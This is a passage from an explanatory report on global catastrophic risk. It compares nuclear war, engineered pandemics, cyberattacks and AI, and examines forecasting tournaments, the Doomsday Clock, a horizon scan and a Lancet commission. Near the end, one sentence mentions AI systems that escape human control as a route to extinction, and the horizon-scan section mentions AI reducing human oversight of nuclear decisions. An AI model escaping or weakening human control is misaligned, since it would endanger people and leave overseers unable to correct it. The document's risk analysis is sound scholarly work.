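International bodies also give uneven attention to different threats. For a 2020 study, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69 percent of explicit mentions of existential risk. Synthetic biology and AI hardly appeared. According to Jehn, Boyd and Wilson proposed addressing the gaps with a UN body for each major threat and another to coordinate them, which would keep specialists working on each threat.

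Limited money is another reason to consider the threats together, because deciding how much to spend on each requires comparing them. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a regular budget of more than €400 million, though much of that pays for other work. The convention has no inspectors to pay, so the gap doesn't prove that governments divide the money badly, but someone who studied only one of the two wouldn't notice it.

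In 2022, the US Congress passed a law with bipartisan support that required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of global catastrophic risks (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The resulting study by Willis and colleagues covers nuclear war, severe pandemics, AI, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, but does not assess cyberattacks separately.

In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* went further and put 17 threats on one scale. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that the commission estimated the harm from 2025 to 2100 in disability-adjusted life years, which count the years of healthy life lost to early death or illness. The commission forecast more than a billion lost years for each threat, according to *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a CSIS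 podcast with the commission's co-chair.

Such a scale makes it possible to compare a war with a disease. In an invented example, a nuclear war kills 800 million people who each had 40 years left, a loss of 32 billion years of life. If the war has a 3 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is about a billion years, the same as from a disease certain to cause the loss of a billion years. If the chance is 0.3 percent, the expected loss is about 100 million years. The comparison therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

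The commission's categories also make it hard to isolate the risk from engineered pathogens. Benton reports that its category for malicious use of AI includes biological weapons. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* lists naturally occurring pandemics as a separate threat. A health minister can't tell from the combined figure how much of the danger comes from biology, and therefore how much to spend on vaccines.

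### The horizon scan of November 2026

The most recent broad argument for shared causes is *A Horizon Scan of Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in the journal *One Earth* in November 2026. Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute, a research organisation, and the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland led a team of 30 authors on four continents. The team looked for emerging or neglected contributors to events that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt the systems everyone depends on.

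In an account of the 2024 preprint, Jehn, who took part, says that 32 scientists submitted 96 issues that they thought others were overlooking. They then cut the list to the 15 that the majority considered most important. Sutherland has run yearly scans of this kind for conservation since 2009. In those scans, experts score the issues privately, discuss them and score them again.

Cremades, another co-author, gives the final ranking:

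1. AI in nuclear weapons systems
2. Governments that lack the capacity to act
3. Failures that spread through the world's food systems and cause famine
4. People displaced by climate change while other crises worsen
5. Uncertainty about how much carbon the oceans will go on absorbing
6. A declining ability to work out together what is true
7. Far more powerful surveillance states
8. AI in biological arms races
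9. The loss of shared truth because of AI
10. Collisions between objects in orbit
11. The collapse of trade after the destruction of key hubs
12. Political radicalisation driven by ecological damage
13. Extreme heat over large areas
14. Autonomous weapons without adequate oversight
15. Sudden warming if people start reflecting sunlight to cool the planet and then stop

The first item on the list combines the nuclear and cyber threats. Jehn explains that AI could speed up nuclear decisions, reduce human oversight and create vulnerabilities to cyberattack that might lead to an accidental launch. The scientists were looking for neglected contributors, so the item's top position doesn't mean it is the most likely catastrophe. Nuclear war itself isn't on the list, presumably because it isn't considered neglected.

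According to Cremades, five of the 15 issues centre on AI and six on climate change, nearly all involve institutions, and many lead to the food system. This pattern reflects the informed opinion of people in many fields rather than a measurement. The scan's diagram links issues that belong to the same categories, so a link doesn't mean anyone has shown that one issue affects the other. Some entries also overlap. The sixth and ninth are hard to tell apart, and a different group of scientists might have merged them and added another issue.

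The scan is also older than its publication date suggests, because the scientists did the work in 2024. Cremades notes that autonomous weapons, expanding surveillance and threats to food and fertiliser trade have since gone from future concerns to current news. AI has changed even faster, and the eighth item, on AI and biology, predates the models that worried Anthropic in 2026. A panel that met today might rank that item higher.

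### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known joint assessment. It first appeared on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight means catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose seven minutes because it looked good. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until his death in 1973. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists in nuclear policy, climate and technology, now sets the time after consulting a board of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates.

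For its first sixty years, the Doomsday Clock was mainly about nuclear weapons. In 2007 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists added climate change and also discussed dangers from the life sciences. Later statements covered cyber threats, disinformation and AI.

In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin cited wars involving nuclear-armed states, the approaching end of New START, worsening climate change, the possible misuse of biology and the rapid spread of AI without enough regulation. It also said that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become more aggressive and nationalistic, which worsened all of these dangers by making it harder for the countries to cooperate on them.

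The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), called the Doomsday Clock a propaganda stunt that doesn't track objective indicators. He noted that the Clock was further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer year of 2007. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replies that the crisis was over within weeks, before anyone could have reset the Clock, and that the Clock reflects longer trends.

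That is a fair answer about 1962, but the board has never published a formula for turning evidence into seconds, so nobody can check whether four seconds was the right distance to move or say what probability 85 seconds stands for. Changes in different threats can also cancel out on a single dial. If the danger of nuclear war fell while the danger from pathogens rose, the hands might stay where they were, even though governments would have good reason to act differently. The board's written statement discusses each threat separately and is far more informative than the time on the clock.

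### What does a link do to the odds?

Assessors who ignore the links between threats can underestimate the chance that two catastrophes both happen, but they can't estimate that chance from the links alone. Suppose that events *A* and *B* each have a 2 percent chance of happening in a decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. Now suppose that *A*, if it happens, raises the chance of *B* to 20 percent. The chance of both is then 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4 percent, ten times as high.

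The overall chance of *B* changes too, because *B* can now happen either after *A* or without it:

P(*B*) = (0.02 × 0.20) + (0.98 × 0.02) = 0.0236, or 2.36 percent.

This assumes that 2 percent is the chance of *B* when *A* has not happened. A forecaster who puts the chance of nuclear war at 2 percent may mean war from any cause, including a cyberattack. In that case the total stays at 2 percent, and the chance of *B* when *A* has not happened is about 1.63 percent.

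| | Independent | Link added to the 2% | Link already within the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of *A* | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of *B* | 2% | 2.36% | 2% |
| Chance of both | 0.04% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Chance of at least one | 3.96% | 3.96% | 3.6% |

As the bottom row shows, the link never makes it more likely that the decade will see at least one catastrophe, because it matters only once *A* has already happened. It does make a double catastrophe more likely, which could still be very important because countries that might have sent help after one disaster would need it themselves after two. The last column also shows how joint assessments can count the same danger twice, by adding the link to an estimate that already includes it.

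The example gives only modest support for joint prevention. If *A* causes the increase, preventing *A* altogether would cut the chance of *B* from 2.36 to 2 percent, a reduction of about 15 percent. Specialists who worked only on *B* would still be working on most of the problem.

A common event with a weak effect can matter more than a rare one with a strong effect. Suppose event *A* has a 50 percent chance of happening in a decade and only doubles the chance of event *B*, from 2 to 4 percent. The overall chance of *B* is then 3 percent, and preventing *A* would remove a third of it. People who study nuclear war therefore have a reason to take an interest in serious cyberattacks, which are far more frequent than pandemics or wars between great powers.

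The result rose tenfold only because the assumed value did, so none of this is evidence that any real link is strong. Nobody has measured how much a cyberattack or an epidemic would raise the chance of nuclear war.

### Different attackers, different inspectors

A similar dispute arose earlier over the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which officials have used for decades to group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 1998 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued for dismantling the concept because the weapons differ so much in their destructiveness and in the defences against them. After the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 study from the Carnegie Endowment concluded that merging three distinct threats had distorted the American debate about whether the war was worth fighting. The phrase covers both chemical shells and nuclear bombs, although they are not equally good reasons to invade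 a country.

Adding cyberattacks makes the group even more mixed, since nuclear strategy relies on deterrence, which does little against criminals. Verification differs just as much. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases and count missiles. Biological inspections are harder because equipment that makes vaccines may also be able to make weapons. With cyber weapons, there may be nothing to count, since anyone can copy a program and hide it.

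Safety practices that work well in one field may not work in another. Computer security specialists often publish the flaws they find once a fix exists, which pushes users to install it. If a biologist published a way to make a disease more dangerous, there would be no comparable fix to send to the world's population.

These are strong objections to a single treaty or strategy, but few advocates of joint treatment want either. Boyd and Wilson, for example, want separate bodies with a coordinator. Advocates can also reply that the differences are part of the reason to study the threats together, because a specialist in only one may not see how dangerous it is that attributing an attack is slow when nuclear decisions are fast.

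### Would the specialists lose out?

A broad programme may end up with staff who know a little about each threat but lack depth in any. In 2018, the US National Security Council merged its directorate for global health security and biodefence with those for arms control and for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Beth Cameron, who had run the health directorate, wrote in March 2020 that closing it had contributed to the slow American response to Covid-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged office, replied that the subjects obviously overlapped and that combining them had made the staff more effective. Both were defending their own offices, and we can't know how the old arrangement would have handled the pandemic.

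Avin and colleagues give an example that suggests some jobs should be kept separate. Before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, and this conflict of interest weakened their supervision. An office responsible for both encouraging biotechnology and preventing its misuse could have the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that joint research has drifted away from specialists on nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues searched for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and grouped them by the references they share. They found ten clusters, including AI, climate change and pandemics, but none for nuclear war, although people have studied it for decades. This is probably partly because historians of deterrence don't need the term "global catastrophic risk". Even so, researchers who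 claim to cover nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk should probably cite more of the specialists who study it.

The same data suggest that when researchers in the field pay more attention to one threat, they pay less to others. In 2020, when Covid-19 spread, publications on pandemics increased while those in every other cluster fell or stayed level. A critic could call this distraction, though a supporter could argue that the field benefits when researchers who already know something about several threats can move to the urgent one.

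Joint work can also make specialists easier to find. Avin and colleagues suggest using their classification to look up which disciplines each scenario needs, so that a government can quickly contact the right experts. This would cost little, and no one would have to become a generalist.

### If everything is connected, what follows?

When "polycrisis" became a fashionable word for many crises at once, the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it as "just history happening". The serious objection behind the joke is that connections are easy to find. Fifteen issues make 105 pairs, and a clever person can think of a connection for almost every pair. A map of those connections cannot be used to predict anything if it would fit any outcome.

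In the 2025 edition of the World Economic Forum's maps of connected risks, which drew on about 900 experts, inequality stood out as the risk that influenced many others, as Jehn notes. A survey can't show whether inequality really drives many dangers or whether people can just imagine a path from it to nearly anything.

Researchers who study systemic risk, the danger that the failure of one part will bring down a whole system, have tried to define more exactly how crises are connected. *Global polycrisis* (2024), by Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues, distinguishes crises that share a source of stress, crises that set off others, and crises that feed back on each other. Each calls for a different remedy. These categories describe crises but don't predict them, and somebody still has to show which one fits a particular case.

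Testing the links between problems is easier with three threats than with fifteen issues. Three threats have only six possible one-way links, and researchers can state each as a claim that could prove false. They have already tested the claim that fear of hackers would push leaders to use nuclear weapons first, and found no support for it in the war game with 115 teams. A map of connections would have included that link because it seemed plausible, without testing it.

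Even a well-tested link would not be enough to decide where money should go. Avin and colleagues, who favour looking across risks, say that a measure relevant to several dangers does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost, effectiveness and the probability of each danger also matter. A narrow measure that works well against one likely threat can be a better use of money than a broad one that helps slightly against several.

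## How large do experts think the risks are, and can their numbers be trusted?

Nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so most published figures are opinions, and they depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, researchers gave a median estimate of 30 percent for nuclear wars killing at least a million people before 2100, 10 percent for at least a billion deaths, and 1 percent for human extinction. The same researchers could seem alarmed or relaxed, depending on which figure was quoted.

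### The main estimates

Toby Ord's figures, from *The Precipice*, are one philosopher's judgment of existential risk over a hundred years, and he meant them to be right only to within a factor of ten or so. Most of the other figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which compared specialists with superforecasters. The nuclear results below are from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the biological ones are from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and Clancy (2023), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

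Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed nuclear specialists for the same institute in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The institute's survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) covered AI and human-caused epidemics. Gavi's *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* reports the only figure here from a disaster model. The survey figures are medians, so half the respondents gave higher answers. Where a row has two estimates, the superforecasters' comes first.

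| Event | Threshold | Period | Who, and when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Toby Ord, 2020 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Toby Ord, 2020 | About 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Over 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 | 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.5% and 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | Over 10% of humanity dies | By 2050 | The same | 1.8% and 3.4% |
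| Nuclear weapons | Over 10% of humanity dies | By 2100 | The same | 4% and 8% |
| Nuclear weapons | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | By 2100 | The same | 0.074% and 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogen | Over 1% of humanity dies | By 2030 | Superforecasters and biosecurity experts, 2022 | 0.25% and 1.2% |
| Engineered pathogen | Over 10% of humanity dies | By 2100 | The same | 0.8% and 3% |
| Engineered pathogen | Extinction | By 2100 | The same | 0.01% and 1% |
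| Other pathogen | Over 1% of humanity dies | By 2030 | The same | 0.5% and 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | Over 10 million deaths | By 2045 | 41 superforecasters and 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | 1% and 5% |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | Over 25 million deaths | Ten years | Disaster model, 2024 | 23% |
| Epidemic that people cause | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 46 experts, 2025 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gains certain abilities |

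Most of the differences between estimates come from the questions asked, but two of the superforecasters' figures conflict. In 2022 they gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 800 million people by 2050. In 2024 a smaller group gave a 1 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million by 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the second figure should be higher, and the slightly shorter period isn't enough to explain why it is lower. The groups had different members and both figures are small, but a difference between 1 percent and 2 percent is too unreliable to base an argument on.

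### Turning a yearly risk into a ten-year risk

Suppose an event has the same probability, *p*, every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through ten is that number multiplied by itself ten times. The chance that the event happens at least once in ten years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

For small risks, the ten-year risk is close to ten times the annual risk *p*. An annual risk of 0.3 percent becomes 3 percent over a decade, and 1.5 percent becomes 14 percent. For large risks, multiplying by ten overstates the result, since 5 percent a year becomes 40 percent, not 50.

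The formula can also convert a risk over many years into an annual one. The nuclear experts' estimate of 5 percent by 2045 covers about 21 years, which implies 0.24 percent a year, or 2.4 percent over ten years. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent implies about 0.5 percent over ten years. The disaster model's estimates of a 23 percent chance of a pandemic in ten years and a 48 percent chance in 25 years both fit a constant risk of 2.6 percent a year.

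A constant annual probability *p* is misleading when the risk changes over time. In the 2022 tournament, biosecurity experts gave a 10.25 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.14 percent a year, or 1.4 percent a decade. But the experts also gave separate figures for 2030 and 2050. Clancy used these to calculate an annual risk of 0.18 percent until 2030, 0.35 percent from then until 2050, and only 0.05 percent after that. This puts the risk for the 2030s at about 3.4 percent, more than twice the even-spread estimate. Clancy warns that the changes over time are small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters, and that there were only 14 biosecurity experts.

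Nuclear risk probably rises and falls with events. The median nuclear expert in the 2024 survey gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 percent chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought a war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The survey ended before the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan and the end of New START, so conditions have changed since the experts gave their estimates.

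Uncertainty about *p* also matters over long periods. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent, the chance of the event over a century is about 54 percent. Putting the average yearly risk, 2.55 percent, into the formula gives 92 percent, which is too high because there is an even chance that the yearly risk is only 0.1 percent, and at that rate a century would probably pass without the event.

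### How the 2022 tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in small teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Many participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

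The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers would be known by 2024 or 2030. They couldn't do this for questions about 2100, so for some of those they rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say, on the theory that someone who expects others to look for the truth will look for it too. This method can also reward people for knowing the prevailing opinion.

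The experts were more worried than the superforecasters on nearly every long-term question, and the gap grew with the severity of the outcome. Their estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was twice the superforecasters' estimate, and their estimate for nuclear extinction was about seven times as high. Their estimate for extinction by an engineered pathogen was a hundred times as high. The institute thinks the nuclear estimates may show that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about how likely a war was.

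Using the experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' can reverse a decision. Clancy, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science is good if it also lets people engineer deadly viruses sooner. The experts' forecasts implied about 20 times as many yearly deaths as the superforecasters', and 140 times the yearly risk of extinction. With the superforecasters' numbers, faster science was worth the danger unless one placed an enormous value on the distant future. In one version of the calculation using the experts' numbers, it was not worth the danger for anyone who valued the future at more than a hundred years of present welfare.

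### Why did four months of argument change so little?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind, even though participants had money at stake and plenty of time. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades.

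Another difficulty is that forecasters disagreed about which past events to count, as the teams' written explanations show. Many forecasters begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened before. For nuclear catastrophes, most participants put this at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some left out the Second World War as too exceptional and also arrived at zero. One team noted that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

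The forecasters also disagreed about near misses. Some listed the known false alarms and crises and estimated the chance that each would have ended in war. But governments may still be hiding some incidents, and nobody knows how close a typical one came to war. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Some also suspected that scientists who predict severe effects want to promote disarmament. A longer debate probably wouldn't have settled these disagreements, because the evidence needed to settle them doesn't exist.

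It might also be reasonable for people to keep their view after hearing a good argument against it. A superforecaster may think that people who choose a career in biosecurity were already worried about the risks, while a biosecurity expert may think that the superforecaster is applying a rule of thumb to a subject that takes years to learn. Each can accept that the other is intelligent and honest without changing their own view.

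### How accurate were the forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

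The forecasters' worst mistakes were about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. Both groups made their final forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

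This is a reason to distrust the tournament's low figures for engineered pathogens, at least insofar as they assumed slow progress in AI. The later study on epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, supports this. It summarises the views of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to match the team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 appeared to have done so already when the researchers tested it in 2025.

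Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, they expected about five times as many successes with AI as occurred. People seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests and overestimated how much that improvement would help a beginner in a laboratory. The 1.5 percent figure depends on both kinds of judgment.

The participants who did best on the 38 short-range questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did worst. The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, but this result gave it no basis for doing so.

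### What is wrong with the methods?

Base rates are most useful for frequent events. When something has not happened in *n* years, statisticians sometimes use the "rule of three" to infer that the yearly risk is probably below 3/*n*. If the risk were higher, there would have been at least a 95 percent chance of an event by now. For 81 years without nuclear war, the limit is 3.7 percent a year, which is too high to rule out any nuclear estimate in the table.

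Pandemics have a longer record, but people interpret it differently. Since 1900, only the 1918 influenza has killed more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, which suggests a risk of about 0.8 percent a year. The tournament's forecasts for non-engineered pathogens imply far less, 0.07 percent a year for the superforecasters and 0.14 percent for the experts, presumably because they thought modern medicine had made the world safer. The disaster model gives 2.6 percent a year for a pandemic that kills 25 million people. The model and the forecasts are hard to reconcile unless very few pandemics that kill 25 million people go on to kill 80 million, about 1 percent of humanity.

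Another method breaks the event into steps, estimates the chance of each and multiplies them. This forces people to state their assumptions, but small errors accumulate. Five steps at 50 percent each give about 3 percent, but if the true chance of each step is 70 percent, the result should be about 17 percent. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, and people often forget that the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

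*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a complex pathogen by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those numbers imply an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths. Smaller outbreaks would reduce the expected deaths in proportion. The estimate is only as reliable as its weakest input, but the model is useful because critics can identify which assumptions they dispute.

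Most people are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. College graduates whom the institute surveyed alongside the tournament put the chance that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity by 2030 at 1 percent, a thousand times the superforecasters' figure. They gave only 2 percent for 2100, a period about ten times as long. Many of them probably meant "very unlikely" and chose the smallest number that came to mind.

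Skilled forecasters also struggle to estimate these risks. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon over London would kill a given person in the next month. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that their answers ranged from 0.000000005 percent to 0.02 percent, a four-million-fold difference. A median of such answers can look precise only because it leaves out the spread.

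The estimates also depend on who was asked. Williams and colleagues wrote to 514 nuclear specialists, and 110 completed the first survey. To get a range of opinion, they asked each person to nominate two colleagues they agreed with and two they disagreed with. Even so, 40 percent of the experts were under 35, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the possible wars would take place. In the 2022 tournament, roughly four in ten experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a leading concern. These experts may still be right, but their median isn't the opinion of the whole profession.

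Older surveys had even fewer respondents. The earliest survey in Williams and colleagues' review asked 11 nuclear experts, who in 1997 gave a 29 percent chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 50 years. The review also reports some results inconsistently. For a 2015 survey of 50 security experts about a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War, its text gives a 5 percent chance over 25 years, but its table gives 6.8 percent by 2030.

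### Can anyone check a forecast of a rare event?

Forecasters of nuclear war don't get the feedback that weather forecasters get, who can quickly check whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they gave a 30 percent chance. In 2005 US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and the median answer was 20 percent. No attack came. The experts may have been too gloomy, but their median answer also implied an 80 percent chance of no attack.

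The tournament's nuclear forecasts for 2030 will be even harder to judge. The superforecasters gave a 99.5 percent chance that no nuclear catastrophe would happen by then, and the nuclear experts gave 99 percent. If none happens, an observer should increase the odds that the superforecasters were right, rather than the experts, by only about half of one percent. If one does happen, the forecasts may never be scored.

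Some of the tournament's designers knew this beforehand. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term events are hard to find. Williams and colleagues add that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, but they still think numbers are better than words. A number makes an estimate clear, even when the estimate is wrong. In 1961 American military chiefs put the odds of a successful invasion at Cuba's Bay of Pigs at 30 percent, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as encouragement.

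### Thorstad's case against high biological estimates

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in a series of essays that many estimates of existential risk are far too high. One of his main targets is Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Thorstad accepts that biological attacks and accidents could kill a great many people, but thinks Ord gives far too little evidence for odds that high.

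A disease that ended humanity would have to reach nearly everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill nearly all of them despite quarantines and new medicines. Very few people would have both the wish and the skill to make one. Thorstad also objects that the published calculations don't support such a high figure. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk using three methods in a 2017 paper on biosecurity. The highest result, about 2 percent in a century, was taken directly from the 2008 Oxford survey. The other two methods gave well under a tenth of 1 percent.

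Defenders of higher estimates say that biosecurity researchers don't want to publish their reasons in a form that might help an attacker. That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with only the researchers' word. A better argument is that a disease need not infect everyone to do permanent harm. Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues argued in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) that food, water and power could fail if enough essential workers died or refused to go to work. Ord's category includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but defenders would still have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and there is very little evidence either way.

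Someone who doubts the high estimates may still want to spend money on prevention. A reader who gives Ord's 1 in 30 only a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise believes the risk is 1 in 100,000, should have an overall estimate of about 1 in 300, because the high figure dominates the average. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone could raise the average by proposing a frightening number. Whether the high figure deserves a 10 percent chance or a 0.01 percent chance depends on the arguments for it, which Thorstad disputes.

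The 2022 tournament gives each side some support. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by an engineered pathogen at 0.01 percent, hundreds of times lower than Ord's figure, though Ord's category is wider. The biosecurity experts' estimate of 1 percent is much closer to his. Thorstad's criticism is strongest for extinction and weakens little of the case for lower death tolls, because the natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions. A person could accept his whole criticism and still consider ten million deaths from an engineered disease a serious possibility.

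### The Lancet Commission of October 2026

Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that a *Lancet* commission compared 17 threats on one scale and put two in a separate category for their "extinction potential": nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are too unlikely before 2100, and mirror life because nobody has made it and it is too early to quantify the danger.

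The other 15 are mostly familiar to any health ministry:

- obesity, smoking, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
- air pollution, climate change, childhood malnutrition, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and natural pandemics
- income inequality, low educational attainment, conventional war and the collapse of international health aid

For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best and worst future from 2025 to 2100 and measured the difference in healthy years of life. Obesity ranked highest of the 15, at 23.1 billion years. The loss from Covid-19 was about 500 million. The scale measures how much harm policy could still prevent, so a common condition that governments can do a lot about ranks above a rarer one they can do little about. The same person may smoke, drink and have high blood pressure, so the totals overlap and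 shouldn't be added together.

The commission had no historical record from which to model extinction. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, found that the commission took its odds from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 0.4 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and AI specialists gave 3 percent. The commission's odds are therefore not an independent estimate, even though it published four years later under a famous medical journal's name. The superforecasters were also the group that did worst at predicting AI progress.

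The tournament's question also differs from the commission's category. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in general, including systems that escape human control, while the commission's category is malicious use by people. The 0.4 and 3 percent figures are therefore not estimates of the chance that somebody will use AI to make an extinction-level disease. For extinction by an engineered pathogen, the same superforecasters gave 0.01 percent, a fortieth of their AI figure, and the biosecurity experts gave 1 percent.

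### Why is there no figure for cyberattack?

Cyberattack is not among the commission's 17 threats, or among the six in the assessment that Willis and colleagues at RAND prepared for the US government in 2024. The tournament's questions about catastrophes covered AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters, with no category for cyberattack.

The simplest explanation is that cyberattacks have killed very few people. To join the commission's list, a threat had to account for the loss of more than a billion healthy years of life. If each victim lost 40 years, that would take 25 million deaths, and the best study of ransomware in American hospitals found a few dozen deaths. The commission would need a strong argument to include a danger with that record, and the pessimists' argument depends on a months-long failure that nobody has seen.

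The 2022 act determined much of RAND's list, naming five of the six threats along with emerging technologies, which Willis and colleagues addressed by assessing AI. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They treated AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse, including by disrupting critical infrastructure, and could have treated cyberattack similarly.

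Sorting deaths by their immediate cause also hides the role of cyberattacks. If hackers disable a hospital and a patient dies of a heart attack, the death certificate will list a heart attack. If a false warning caused by hackers leads to a nuclear war, the victims would count under nuclear weapons in every survey in the table.

The omission is therefore weak evidence that cyberattacks are harmless, and no evidence about their part in starting a war. The best-known probability for a very large cyberattack comes from Lloyd's, but it concerns lost output, and it is unclear whether it covers one year or five. There is no estimate of deaths from cyberattacks that can be compared with those for nuclear war and engineered disease.

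## Which is the greatest danger in the next ten years?

Experts rank these threats differently, and some think they shouldn't be ranked at all. They disagree about facts, such as how many people could make a dangerous pathogen, but they also mean different things by "greatest". Some mean the threat most likely to occur, some the one that could kill the most people, and others the one growing fastest.

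### Nuclear war, because the weapons are ready

Anyone who wanted to cause a global catastrophe with a pathogen or a cyberattack would probably first have to develop the means. Russia and the United States already have about 2,000 nuclear warheads ready to launch at short notice, so a nuclear war could start today.

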